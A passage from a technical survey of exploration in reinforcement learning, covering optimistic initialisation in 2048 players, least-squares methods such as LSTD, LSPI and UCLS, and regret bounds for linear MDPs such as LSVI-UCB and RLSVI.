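In the larger network, the same rule could end exploration too soon. With an initial value of 80,000, it never produced a 32,768 tile, although ordinary learning did. Guei and colleagues got better results by using ordinary learning for the first 90% of training and temporal coherence for the rest, which gave an average score of 370,907 from an initial value of 320,000. Using temporal coherence for the last 90% instead gave an average of 298,673.

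### How much of the gain came from optimism

The 19% gain depends heavily on the step size. In his dissertation, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, Guei (2023) used the two-phase schedule to train two networks from each starting point. Scores averaged 362,922 from a zero start and 370,874 from a start of 320,000, a difference of only 2%. The networks reached a 32,768 tile in 20.9% of games from the zero start and 23.8% from the optimistic one. The networks in the table had their step size cut to a tenth halfway through training and again at three-quarters, whereas this schedule kept it at 0.1 for the first 90 million games. Keeping the step size large for longer apparently offset most of the disadvantage of starting at zero.

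The same experiment shows why random moves had failed. An ε-greedy agent that started with ε = 0.01 averaged 257,531, and one that started with ε = 0.1 averaged 221,984. Neither reached a 32,768 tile. New tiles average 2.2, so building that tile takes about 15,000 moves. Even at ε = 0.01, around 150 of those moves would be random, and a single bad move can ruin the board. An optimistic agent explores without making moves it believes are poor.

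The best program used separate networks for the early and late game, looked six moves ahead, and simplified boards with very large tiles before evaluating them. It averaged 625,377 points and reached a 32,768 tile in 72% of games, compared with 609,104 points and 70% for the previous record. Both averages have margins of error of about 40,000 points, so the scores alone do not establish an improvement. Without optimism, the new program averaged 592,390 points, again with overlapping margins.

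The optimistic start improved consistency more clearly. Without search, the two-stage network averaged 404,288 ± 2,583 points from an optimistic start and 386,078 ± 17,104 from zero.

The new program also needed only a fifth as many weights as the previous record holder, but it trained on 200 million games, compared with about 4 million for the earlier program. The training took 66 hours on one processor.

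Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Data Utilization in Game AI*, still ranked this program as the best 2048 player overall, although a neural network that searched three moves ahead came close with 563,511 points. In November 2026, the program's score of 625,377 was still the highest in the 2048 comparison in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026).

The long training also made some weights strongly negative, again because weights are shared. Patterns of small tiles appear throughout a game, so their weights rise early in each game and fall near its end. Patterns of large tiles appear only near the end, so their weights mostly fall. In one trained network, Guei found weights ranging from −583,979 to 703,657. A position with unusually many large-tile patterns can therefore have a negative estimate, although no return in 2048 can be negative.

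In extreme cases, more than half of the positions at the far end of a search had negative estimates. Since a finished game counts as zero, the search could then rank a move that lost immediately above one that kept the game going. Guei corrected this by treating negative estimates as zero during the search and adding one point for every move survived. In preliminary tests, changing the learning rule to prevent negative estimates only made them less severe and did not clearly improve the scores.

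## Solvers that overwrite the starting weights

The agents in the previous section changed their weights a little after each step, so an optimistic start could last for thousands of updates. A closed-form solver instead computes the weights from all the data, without using the starting weights.

### Least-squares temporal-difference learning

Bradtke and Barto (1996) introduced the standard solver of this kind, least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD). Let x be the features of the current state and action, and x′ those of the next. Ordinary temporal-difference learning changes the weights by αδx after each step. LSTD finds the weights at which these changes would add up to zero over all the data:

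Σ x(r + γx′ᵀw − xᵀw) = 0.

Moving the terms that contain w to one side gives a system of linear equations, Aw = b, where

A = Σ x(x − γx′)ᵀ and b = Σ xr.

The matrix A has one row and one column per feature and records which features follow which. The vector b records the rewards that came with each feature. After every step, the agent adds one term to A and one to b, and can then discard the step. The solution, w = A⁻¹b, contains no step size or starting weights.

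In *Technical Update*, Boyan (2002) lists this independence from an arbitrary initial estimate among the advantages of LSTD. It is an advantage for predicting the value of a fixed policy, but it removes a greedy agent's only reason to try anything new if the agent relies on its starting values to explore.

In the unrewarded loop from the section on tables, with one feature equal to 1 and γ = 0.99, n tries give A = 0.01n and b = 0, so the weight is zero after one try. Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 needed 693 updates to halve the starting value.

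Boyan also showed that with a table, LSTD gives exactly the values an agent would get by counting transitions, building a model from the counts and solving it. LSTD therefore removes optimism for the same reason that planning does when it runs until the estimates stop changing.

In return, LSTD needs less data. In Boyan's comparisons with ordinary temporal-difference learning on a 13-state chain and on backgammon positions, LSTD reached a given accuracy with far fewer trajectories or games. With K features, it takes on the order of K² operations per step and K³ to solve the equations, although recursive versions avoid the K³ step. In backgammon with 136 weights, LSTD ran much more slowly but was still ahead of the best competitor after about ten seconds of computing.

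### From prediction to control

*Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2003) turned LSTD into a method for choosing actions. The algorithm, LSPI, estimates the action values of a policy, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats. When it builds A, it sets x′ to the features of the next state and the action the current policy would choose there. The agent can therefore reuse the same samples to evaluate every new policy, whatever policy collected them.

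From a fairly small number of trials with random actions, LSPI learned to balance a pendulum and to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. With the same features, Q-learning usually let the bicycle fall over long before it could have reached the target.

Random data are enough only if random actions reach the states that matter. In the 50-move chain from the first section, they would almost never reach the reward, so b and every weight would be zero. Under LSPI's error bound, if every estimate, for every state and action, is within ε of the true value of the policy, the final estimates are within 2γε/(1−γ)² of optimal. At γ = 0.99 that is 19,800ε, and an agent cannot keep ε small for actions it has never tried.

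LSPI leaves data collection to the user. *Randomised Bayesian Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (2019) notes that early online versions explored with ε-greedy action selection, and proposes a randomised alternative.

### Optimism by accident

Before the agent has tried an action, there are no data for estimating that action's weight. The corresponding row of A contains only zeros, so the equations have no unique solution. The usual remedy is to add a small number η, called a regulariser, to each diagonal entry of A. Many programs store A⁻¹ directly and start it at 1/η on the diagonal, which has the same effect.

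Consider a one-step task with a separate feature for each action. After n tries of an action, its weight is

w = (sum of rewards)/(n + η).

This is the average reward the agent would have seen if it had also made η imaginary tries, each with a reward of zero. An untried action has a weight of zero.

Suppose η = 1, arm A always gives −1 and arm B always gives −0.8. After one try, A's estimate is −0.5, which is too high, but B's is still zero, so the agent tries B. A's estimate falls to −0.8 on its fourth try, while B's stays above −0.8, so the agent tries A at most four times and then plays B forever.

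If we add 2 to every reward, A gives 1 and B gives 1.2, so B is still better by 0.2. But if the agent tries A first, A's estimate becomes 0.5 while B's stays at zero, so the agent never tries B. The regulariser pulls estimates towards zero, which is optimistic when returns are negative and pessimistic when they are positive.

The same holds in tasks with many states. When values are stored in a table, adding η to the diagonal is equivalent to adding η imaginary, unrewarded transitions from each action to the end of the episode. Szita and Lőrincz's model also had an imaginary transition, but it led to the Garden of Eden and its maximum reward.

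How long the effect lasts depends on a detail of the program. If A is a sum over all steps, a fixed η matters less and less. Many programs instead divide A and b by the number of steps T. Adding a constant η to the averaged matrix then gives

w = (sum of rewards)/(n + ηT),

so the number of imaginary tries grows with time. When rewards are negative, the estimate for a neglected action drifts back up towards zero, and the agent eventually tries it again. In the example with rewards of −1 and −0.8, an agent with η = 0.01 would go on taking the worse action about 4% of the time.

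### Mountain Car and the one-state task

In 2018, Kumaraswamy and colleagues tested whether η had been doing the work of an exploration strategy. They ran LSTD with greedy choice and no deliberate optimism, and regularised it in two ways:

- **LSTD-in** adds η to the diagonal of A, as above.
- **LSTD-out** leaves A alone and minimises |Aw − b|² + η|w|², which penalises large weights.

They tried each with a constant η and with one that faded over time.

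The first task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top, so an estimate of zero is optimistic. LSTD-in could learn an optimal policy with either kind of η if it was large enough. However, the worst run with a constant η was very poor. LSTD-out could not learn an optimal policy, and the paper does not explain the difference.

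All the variants failed in the one-state task, where left always gives 1 and right is noisy but averages 2. If the agent tries left first, left's estimate becomes positive while right's stays at zero, so it keeps choosing left. If it tries right first and receives −5 or −2, it switches to left and stays there. With ties broken at random, at least 70% of runs therefore end with the agent choosing left forever.

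Adding ε-greedy choice, with ε decaying from 0.1, solved the task when η was small but not when it was large. The formula for a constant η may explain this. If the agent prefers left and tries right on only 5% of steps, the average reward for right is multiplied by 0.05/(0.05 + η). Ignoring noise, right then looks better than left only if η is below about 0.056.

These experiments change the interpretation of some earlier findings that LSTD could reach optimal policies with very little random exploration in tasks that give a negative reward at each step. Kumaraswamy and colleagues attribute this success to η, and cite *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay* (Vanseijen and Sutton, 2015) as an example.

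### Shrinking towards an optimistic weight

If the regulariser is going to pull weights towards something, it can pull them towards an optimistic value w₀ instead of zero:

w = (A + ηI)⁻¹(b + ηw₀),

where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the one-step task this gives (sum of rewards + ηw₀)/(n + η), so each of the η imaginary tries now has a reward of w₀. For the unrewarded loop with w₀ = 100 and η = 1, the value after n tries is 100/(1 + 0.01n). This is exactly what Szita and Lőrincz's model gives.

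The method does well in the one-state task if η suits the noise. Let w₀ = 10, the largest reward. Left's estimate stays above 1, so the agent abandons right for good only if right's estimate ever falls to 1 or below. The probability of that is between 35% and 51% with η = 1, and about 1 in 1,000 with η = 10. With η = 10, left's estimate falls below 2 after only about 80 tries of left, compared with around 2,200 for Sarsa with a step size of 0.001.

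The regulariser lets the agent average over all its data, whereas a constant step size eventually makes failure certain. But as in Szita and Lőrincz's model, the excess fades faster than sampling error does, so η has to be large enough at the start. Doubling the noise would require an η about four times as large for the same level of safety.

Levine, Mankowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same formula for a different purpose. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values, and recomputed its last layer by least squares every 500,000 steps. Without regularisation, the results were poor. The solver used only recent data, so it lost what the network had learned earlier. Most features were also zero (96% after training on the game Breakout), which made the equations unstable.

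They therefore set w₀ to the network's own last-layer weights. With η = 1, the method learned significantly better than DQN in all three Atari games whose learning curves they compared. These weights are not optimistic, so the experiment is evidence that a solver can preserve earlier estimates, but not that it can explore. An optimistic w₀ is harder to choose for a network because its features change during training.

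A Kalman filter, another recursive method, starts with both weights and a measure of how uncertain each weight is. *Generalized Kalman filter based temporal difference reinforcement learning* (2026) uses one to build approximate Bayesian versions of Sarsa and Q-learning. The agent can either draw values at random from its current distribution over them or add a bonus for uncertainty to the mean estimate.

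### Treating unfamiliar actions as the best possible

In 2009, Li, Littman and Mansley combined LSPI with R-MAX. Their algorithm, LSPI-Rmax, puts the optimism into the data, so solving the equations again does not remove it.

Kumaraswamy and colleagues describe a version that updates A and b after every step:

1. If the agent takes an unfamiliar action, it ignores the observed reward and records a value of G_max. It does this by adding xxᵀ to A and G_max x to b.
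2. If the action is familiar but the next state is not, it records r + γG_max.
3. If both are familiar, it adds the ordinary LSTD terms.
4. It also records a value of G_max for every unfamiliar action it could have taken in the current state but did not.

Familiar actions that lead towards unfamiliar ones inherit high values through the equations, so the method can in principle produce deep exploration.

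With tile coding, a count for each state would be useless because the agent rarely visits the same state twice. The algorithm keeps a count for each feature, and treats an action as familiar once the smallest count among its active features exceeds a threshold, which was 5 in these experiments. That smallest count can be higher than the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. In the previous section's example, every tile active at 0.5 was also active at 0.4 or 0.6. Trying an action six times in each of those two states would make it familiar at 0.5, even if the agent had never been there.

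### A confidence bound for LSTD

Kumaraswamy and colleagues proposed Upper-Confidence Least-Squares (UCLS), an algorithm that computes the agent's uncertainty explicitly. It starts from a bound on LSTD's error when the agent follows a fixed policy.

Let w* be the weights that LSTD would reach with unlimited data. Each observed reward can be written as

r = (x − γx′)ᵀw* + ν,

where ν is whatever w* fails to explain. It includes random rewards, random transitions and the limits of the features. To spread each error over several earlier steps, UCLS replaces the first x in A and b with an eligibility trace z, a fading sum of recent feature vectors. It also uses averages instead of sums. Substituting the expression for r into LSTD's solution gives

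w = w* + A⁻¹ν̄,

where ν̄ is the average of zν. The error in the weights therefore solves the same equations as the weights themselves, with noise in place of reward. Uncertainty about later states affects the values of earlier ones just as later rewards do.

The next step is to turn the size of this error into a confidence radius. The inequality behind UCB1 requires independent samples, but successive steps in a task depend on each other. Chebyshev's inequality does not need independence. For any random quantity with a finite variance, the probability of being within √(1/p) standard deviations of the mean is at least 1 − p. LSTD also has a small bias when data are limited, and allowing for it raises the factor to √((p+1)/p). With probability at least 1 − p,

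xᵀw* ≤ xᵀw + √((p+1)/p) × √(xᵀCx), where C = E[A⁻¹ν̄ν̄ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀ].

This leaves out a term that disappears once A is invertible. At p = 0.1 the factor is √11, or about 3.3. If the errors were normally distributed, a factor of 1.3 would be enough, so not assuming normality makes the radius about two and a half times as large.

### Noise that differs between actions

UCLS lets the variance of the noise depend on the state and action, whereas many earlier methods assumed it was the same everywhere. In the one-state task, with a separate feature for each action, an action's radius after n tries is 3.3 times the standard deviation of its own rewards, divided by √n. Right has a standard deviation of about 5.25, so its radius is 1.7 after 100 tries. Left's rewards never vary, so the radius calculated from its data is zero.

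If the agent used right's standard deviation for both actions, it would have to try left about 300 times to bring left's radius below the gap of 1. It would learn nothing from those tries, because left always gives the same reward.

### From the bound to an algorithm

An agent that learns to act keeps changing its policy and has no access to w*, so UCLS replaces several quantities in the bound with approximations.

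A and b are exponential averages that give more weight to recent data. Each new step has a weight of β, and all earlier weights are multiplied by 1 − β. With β = 0.001, a step loses half its weight after 693 more steps, so data from old policies gradually fade. Vanseijen and Sutton's "forgetful LSTD" had also adapted the method to control.

The agent cannot observe the noise ν, because that would require knowing w*, so it uses its current temporal-difference error δ instead. This error tends to be larger while the agent's weights are wrong. The radius is then too large, and the agent may explore more than necessary.

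UCLS updates an entry of C only when both of its features have a non-zero trace. If it updated all of C at every step, features the agent had not yet encountered would keep contributing zeros, which would shrink the estimated uncertainty for states the agent had never visited.

The agent maintains an approximate inverse of A and uses it to move the weights w towards the solution of Aw = b, because inverting A at every step would be slow and sometimes unstable.

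At each step, the agent takes the action with the largest xᵀw + √((1 + 1/p)xᵀCx).

### The optimistic start inside UCLS

The covariance matrix C itself needs starting values. If they are too low, a noisy place that the agent has visited will have a larger radius than one it has never seen. UCLS starts each diagonal entry at 1 and keeps track of the largest squared error it has estimated for any weight, c_max. Whenever c_max rises, the algorithm adds

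(1 − β)^k × (new c_max − old c_max)

to each diagonal entry, where k is the number of updates that entry has had. The result is the same as if every entry had started at the new c_max. If c_max rises from 1 to 5, an entry that has never changed also rises from 1 to 5, while one that has had 693 updates rises by only 2.

This is optimistic initialisation applied to the uncertainty instead of the value. In a task with no rewards until the goal, it is the only source of optimism at first. All rewards so far are zero, so all weights and temporal-difference errors are zero, and the data add nothing to the radius.

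In such a task with eight active tiles, each with a feature value of 1, the radius starts at √(11 × 8), or about 9.4. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, this radius is well above the largest possible return. Each update multiplies the entries by 0.999, so the radius halves after about 1,390 updates. But the starting radius does not depend on G_max. In an endless task with four active tiles, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the radius would start at about 6.6, while G_max is 100.

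This part of the radius also does not pass from one state to another, because the agent adds it when choosing an action but not in the learning target. In the ten-move chain from the section on confidence bounds, UCLS with a table would do no better than the agent with a local count bonus, which needed about 1,000 episodes to find the reward. The equations can pass uncertainty back to earlier states only after the agent has seen some noise or reward.

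### Three tests

In 2018, Kumaraswamy and colleagues tested UCLS on small tasks so that they could tune the competing methods thoroughly and average over many runs. They gave each agent 50,000 steps and averaged over 200 runs for the first two tasks and 100 for the third.

| Task | Rewards | Result for UCLS |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Mountain Car | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | learned fastest and had the best final performance |
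| Puddle World, a square with two puddles to avoid | −1 per step, with large penalties in the puddles | learned about as fast as UCBootstrap and had the best final performance |
| River Swim, with continuous positions | 0.005 downstream, 1 upstream, where swimming often fails | learned more slowly than DGPQ at first, but both came close to optimal |

UCBootstrap estimates confidence intervals by resampling its recent weights. DGPQ represents values with Gaussian processes, which are flexible statistical models that need a lot of computation, and starts those values at the highest possible level. The comparison also included LSPI-Rmax, RLSVI and ε-greedy Sarsa.

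UCLS kept the same settings throughout, including p = 0.1, while the others used the best settings from a large search. In Puddle World it completed about 1,200 episodes, or one every 42 steps on average, including its early exploration. LSPI-Rmax did poorly in all three tasks, possibly because its artificial values of G_max stay in the averages after an action becomes familiar and fade only at the rate set by β. RLSVI showed no significant learning within 50,000 steps.

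In River Swim, UCLS reached an optimal policy for every p between 0.00001 and 0.1. Lowering p from 0.1 to 0.00001 made the radius about 95 times as large and slowed learning.

The main comparison left out Sarsa with optimistic initialisation, which Kumaraswamy and colleagues do not regard as a general strategy for exploration. They report in an appendix that it performed "remarkably well" in all three tasks. In Puddle World, UCLS only matched Sarsa's policy. None of the tasks changed over time, and their tile features suited optimistic starting weights, so the experiments did not test UCLS where it should have the greatest advantage over this much simpler method.

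UCLS-L, a variant that needs less computation, replaces the matrices with vectors and updates them with fixed step sizes. It lost more reward early on in two of the tasks but learned the optimal policy by the end. In Sparse Mountain Car it learned faster than UCLS and found a better policy, probably because Kumaraswamy and colleagues had tuned its radius for the task.

### The comparison with a single variance

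They also tested GV-UCB, a version with one variance for all states and actions. It greatly overestimated the uncertainty in River Swim and performed badly, which they took as evidence for letting the noise vary.

The formula for GV-UCB's radius contains an error that could explain much of this result. The average of T independent errors with variance σ² has variance σ²/T, but the formula replaces C with σ²E[A⁻¹z̄z̄ᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀ], where z̄ is the average trace, without dividing by T. In a one-step task with a single feature that always equals 1, both A and z̄ are 1, so the radius is 3.3σ after both ten tries and a million. GV-UCB would therefore explore far too much even in a task where the noise is the same everywhere, so the experiment does not show how much state-dependent variance helps.

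### What the bound does not cover

The proof applies to a fixed policy, but UCLS changes its policy as it learns. Even for a fixed policy, the upper bound is on xᵀw*, where w* are the best weights LSTD can find with the given features. If the features represent the values poorly, xᵀw* may be well below the true value, and the upper bound may be too.

UCLS also keeps p, the permitted probability of error, constant. In UCB1 this probability falls as t^−4, which limits the total number of mistakes over a long run. With p fixed at 0.1, the bound allows a 10% chance of error each time, however long the agent has been learning.

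The radius also doesn't shrink to zero, although the Optimistic Values Theorem requires it to. A constant β gives the agent a limited memory, so random rewards keep moving its estimates. If the agent always took right in the one-state task, the radius would settle at about 0.4. A nonzero radius helps the agent keep exploring if the task changes, but it means the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for a fixed task with noisy rewards.

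Kumaraswamy and colleagues give no regret bound for UCLS and write that proving one would be "a substantial breakthrough". They suggest that a proof might be possible if the radius changed much more slowly than the value estimates. The agent could then evaluate an almost fixed policy before its optimism changed, much as in Delayed Q-learning.

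## Confidence bounds from linear regression

UCLS, the least-squares method in the previous section, uses its confidence radius only to choose actions and has no regret bound. In some tasks with fixed features, an agent can also include a similar radius in its learning targets, and researchers have proved that it then explores efficiently. This radius comes from ordinary linear regression.

### The elliptical radius

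Consider a one-step task first. The i-th try has a feature vector φᵢ with d entries and gives a reward rᵢ = φᵢᵀw⋆ + νᵢ, where w⋆ holds the true weights and νᵢ is noise that averages zero. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, gives the estimate

w = Λ⁻¹ Σ φᵢrᵢ, where Λ = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The matrix Λ adds up the outer products of all past feature vectors, plus a regulariser λ on the diagonal. Substituting the expression for rᵢ gives the error in the weights:

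w − w⋆ = Λ⁻¹(Σ φᵢνᵢ − λw⋆).

The agent needs to know how far off its estimate is for one particular feature vector φ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits that error into two factors:

|φᵀ(w − w⋆)| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) × √((w − w⋆)ᵀΛ(w − w⋆)).

The first factor is the width. It depends on φ and on what the agent has tried, but not on the rewards. The second factor is a single number for the whole data set. If β is a limit that this number rarely exceeds, the true value is, with high probability, at most

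φᵀw + β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the bound in which β grows mainly as √d times the standard deviation of the noise. The bound holds at all steps simultaneously, even when each φᵢ depends on earlier rewards, as it does when a greedy agent chooses the actions.

Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the agent has made 100 visits along the first axis and one along the second. Then Λ has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) interprets 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as the effective number of samples in the direction of φ.

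| Feature vector φ | Width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 101 |
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.57 | 3.1 |

The third vector has a large component along the well-explored axis, but its width is close to that of the second because most of its uncertainty comes from the other axis. If the agent tries the third vector once, that vector's effective samples rise by exactly one, to 4.1. The width for (0, 1) also falls, from 0.71 to 0.62, although the agent has not tried (0, 1) again.

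The weights that fit the data well enough form an ellipse around w, long in directions with little data and short in directions with a lot. The upper confidence bound is the highest value that any weights in this ellipse give to φ. With a table, each entry has its own feature, so the radius for an entry tried n times is β/√(n + λ), the count-based bonus from earlier.

### Uncertainty that survives shared weights

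In the earlier tile-coding example, position 0.5 shared four of its eight tiles with 0.4 and the other four with 0.6. Learning that an action was worth 0 at 0.4 and 0.6 therefore removed all the optimism about that action at 0.5.

The elliptical width at 0.5 starts at √8, or about 2.8, and never falls below 2, however often the agent visits 0.4 and 0.6. Those visits determine the sum of the eight weights at each position, but not how each sum divides between the tiles that 0.5 shares and the tiles it does not. If β is set so that the bonus at 0.5 starts at 100, the bonus cannot fall below about 71 until the agent collects data that separate those weights.

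The radius covers only uncertainty about the weights, however, and is valid only if the features can represent the values. Suppose the estimate is a straight line, w₀ + w₁x, and the agent makes 100 visits to each of x = −1 and x = 1. The width is then 0.10 at the two ends and 0.07 at x = 0, where the agent has never been. This is correct if the values lie on a line, because the values at the ends determine the value in the middle, but if the values peak in the middle, the estimate is wrong where the width is smallest.

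### Linear MDPs

With many steps, the target of each regression contains the estimated value of the next state, including that state's own bonus. For the regression to make sense, the average of this target must be a linear function of φ. Jin and colleagues guarantee this by assuming a linear MDP, in which

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′) and r(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ.

The agent knows the features φ but not μ or θ, and both may differ at each step of an episode.

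The assumption is easiest to picture when the features are positive and sum to 1. There are then d unknown distributions over next states, and each action draws its next state from a mixture of them, with the features as the known weights. An action with features (0.9, 0.1) uses the first distribution 90% of the time and the second 10%. After this action, the average of any function V of the next state is 0.9 times its average under the first distribution plus 0.1 times its average under the second. This average is linear in the features even if V contains square roots and caps.

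The action values of every policy are therefore linear in φ. The agent needs to learn only d weights for each step of the episode, rather than the distributions themselves, which may cover infinitely many states.

### LSVI-UCB

Jin and colleagues' algorithm, LSVI-UCB, works in episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Before each episode it goes backwards from step H to step 1 and does the following at each step h:

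1. Compute Λ_h from the feature vectors of all past actions at that step, with λ = 1.
2. Give each past transition the target r + max Q_{h+1}(s′,a′), using the values it has just computed for the next step. After the last step, the value is zero.
3. Fit the weights w_h to these targets by ridge regression.
4. Set Q_h(s,a) = min{φᵀw_h + β√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ), H}.

The agent then plays the episode greedily. In the first episode the weights are zero, but the bonus for any feature vector of length 1 is β, which the cap reduces to H. Untried actions therefore start at the maximum without optimistic starting weights. Since the next step's bonus is part of the target, the method can also produce deep exploration.

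The estimates stay optimistic by the same backward induction as for a table, as long as the bonus is at least as large as the error caused by noise. Choosing β is difficult because the regression inequality needs noise that averages zero, but the agent has computed the next state's value from the same transitions it is now fitting. Jin and colleagues therefore prove the inequality for every value function the algorithm could produce. Each such function depends on a d × d matrix, and making the inequality hold for all of them raises β from order H√d to order Hd.

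The regret bound then follows from a fact about the widths. Each visit to a direction with a large width shrinks that width, so over K episodes the squared widths at one step add up to only about d, ignoring logarithms. The widths themselves therefore add up to at most √(dK). Multiplying by β = dH and by H steps gives dH²√(dK), which in terms of the total number of steps T = KH is

√(d³H³T).

The new bound does not include the number of states. The best tabular rate is √(H²SAT), so the new bound is lower only if the task has more than d³H state-action pairs. With ten features and ten-step episodes, the threshold is 10,000 pairs.

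If there is a positive minimum gap between the best and second-best actions, the same algorithm has much lower regret in the long run. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves an upper bound of order d³H⁵ log(T)/gap, and a lower bound of order dH/gap for any algorithm.

### Closing the gap

He and colleagues reduced the main term of the regret to d√(H³K), or dH√T. This matches a lower bound that Zhou and colleagues had proved in 2021, apart from logarithms, and is √(dH) times lower than the LSVI-UCB bound. Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, makes three changes:

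- **Weighted regression.** A transition counts for more if the value of the next state varies little. This saves a factor of √H.
- **A fixed target for most of the proof.** The optimistic value is the sum of the optimal value, which never changes, and an error that shrinks. Only the error depends on the agent's data, so only that part needs the expensive argument about every possible function. This saves a factor of √d.
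- **Rare updates.** The agent recomputes its values only when the determinant of some Λ_h has doubled. With ten features and ten-step episodes, that happens on the order of 1,600 times in 100,000 episodes.

Rare updates also make the algorithm faster. LSVI-UCB reprocesses all its data before every episode, so its total running time grows with the square of the number of episodes. The running time of LSVI-UCB++ grows roughly linearly.

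Hu and colleagues (2022) had claimed the same rate earlier in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, but their proof contained an error in constructing an extra, "over-optimistic" value function. They fixed it by adopting the rare updates of He and colleagues.

These rates again describe extremely long runs. With d = H = 10, a run of a million steps and a 5% chance of failure, LSVI-UCB's bonus exceeds H until the agent has about 2,000 effective samples in a direction, even if the unspecified constant in β is only 1. Covering all ten directions that well takes at least 20,000 episodes. For the same d and H, the second term in the full bound for LSVI-UCB++, d⁷H⁸, is 10^15. An agent can lose at most ten units of reward per episode, so the bound is vacuous until about 10^14 episodes. As with UCBVI, a practical version needs a much smaller bonus than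 the theorem covers.

### Random noise instead of a radius

RLSVI, the randomised algorithm from the first section, also uses Λ. At each step of its backward pass, it draws the weights from a normal distribution with mean w and covariance σ²Λ⁻¹. The estimate for φ then has a standard deviation of σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is the elliptical radius with σ in place of β. In the two-feature example, the standard deviation is about 0.10σ for (1, 0) and 0.71σ for (0, 1).

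The values remain linear in the features, because the noise is in the weights and the algorithm adds no square root.

Osband and colleagues argue that separate bonuses for each state can waste data. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent uncertainty of 1. Adding a confidence radius at every step raises the plan's value by 10, as if every step could go well at once. The standard deviation of the total is √10, or about 3.2, and random draws reproduce that figure.

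The disadvantage is that a random draw may be pessimistic. Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, proved the first worst-case regret bound for a version of RLSVI with features, in approximately linear MDPs. They compare the total error in the estimates with the total random noise that the algorithm adds, along the path that an optimal policy would take. They set the noise so that one standard deviation of its total equals the worst plausible total error. The noise then outweighs the error with probability at least 16%, so the agent is optimistic in at least about one episode in six.

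That extra noise raises the regret bound to order d²H²√T, which is √(dH) times the bound for LSVI-UCB. Zanette and colleagues left open whether randomised methods can avoid this extra factor.

With little data, the random weights can also produce estimates far outside the possible range, and these errors grow as the backward pass continues. LSVI-UCB can cap its values at H, but capping a random value removes some of the upward noise and leaves the downward noise, which makes the agent less likely to be optimistic. Zanette and colleagues instead assign the highest possible remaining reward to any action whose width is above an upper threshold, much as R-MAX does for unknown actions. If the width is between a lower threshold and the upper one, they blend this default with the random estimate.

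At the theoretical settings, an agent would use the default for a very long time, because the threshold corresponds to d³H³ effective samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = H = 10, this is a million samples. Zanette and colleagues note that randomised methods often do better in practice than optimistic ones, despite having weaker bounds. However, RLSVI did not learn within 50,000 steps in the UCLS experiments.

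### Features that almost fit

Real features rarely represent values exactly, and a small misfit can become a large error. Suppose an action has a single feature, equal to 0.1 in state X and 1 in state Y, and the action's true value is 0 in X and 1 in Y. A weight of 1 then predicts the value correctly in Y and is off by only 0.1 in X.

If the agent has tried the action only in X, its estimated weight is 0, and so is its estimate for Y. The error there is 1, ten times the misfit, and the radius does not reflect it. More data in X shrink the radius without improving the estimate. With λ = 1 and β = 1, which would be enough if the values were exactly linear, the radius in Y is 0.5 after 300 tries in X and 0.1 after 9,900. If the agent has an alternative in Y worth 0.5, it will choose that from then on and never discover its mistake.

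Jin and colleagues handle this by making β grow with the number of episodes k. If the transition probabilities and rewards are within ζ of a linear MDP, they add a term of order ζH√(dk) to β. This keeps the agent optimistic, but the algorithm needs ζ as an input, and its regret increases by about ζdHT.

This extra regret grows in proportion to time. With d = H = 10 and a misfit of 1%, it is one unit of reward per step, which is the most an agent can lose, so the bound is uninformative. With a misfit of 0.1%, it is 0.1 per step, or one unit per episode. The corresponding term in the bound of Zanette and colleagues is εdH(1 + εdH²)T, which is twice as large for ε = 0.001 with the same d and H.

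### When the bonus does not fit

The linear MDP assumption is strong because it makes the expected value of every function of the next state linear in the features. Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker condition. It requires only that if the agent's values at step h+1 are linear in the features, the correct targets at step h are linear too. It covers linear MDPs and the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control theory.

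LSVI-UCB can fail under this condition because its bonus is not linear. It gives φ and −φ the same bonus, but any linear function gives them opposite values. Suppose each action at step 1 leads to a state whose only action has the same feature vector as the action just taken. Any linear value function at step 2 then backs up to a linear one at step 1. But if the data contain (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, and both have a bonus of 0.71β, the best linear fit to the bonus is zero, so the agent learns nothing at step 1 about the uncertainty at step 2.

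ELEANOR avoids local bonuses by searching over all plausible weights for every step together and choosing the most favourable combination. Neu and Pike-Burke list its regret as dH√T for linear MDPs, but the algorithm has to solve a difficult non-convex problem before each episode.

Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, describe attempts to find a faster method. In 2024, Golowich and Moitra designed bonuses that preserve linearity, but the data and computation they need grow exponentially with the number of actions. In 2025, Wu and colleagues considered tasks in which taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. They added random noise only in directions with no data, which prevents the noise from growing as it passes back through an episode. Their algorithm requires a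 subroutine that can search all state-action pairs for the one with the highest linear score.

Mhammedi and colleagues removed that requirement. Their method also assumes deterministic transitions, but it allows random rewards and starting states. It explores first and looks for reward afterwards:

1. For each step of the episode, the agent keeps track of the feature directions it has learned to reach.
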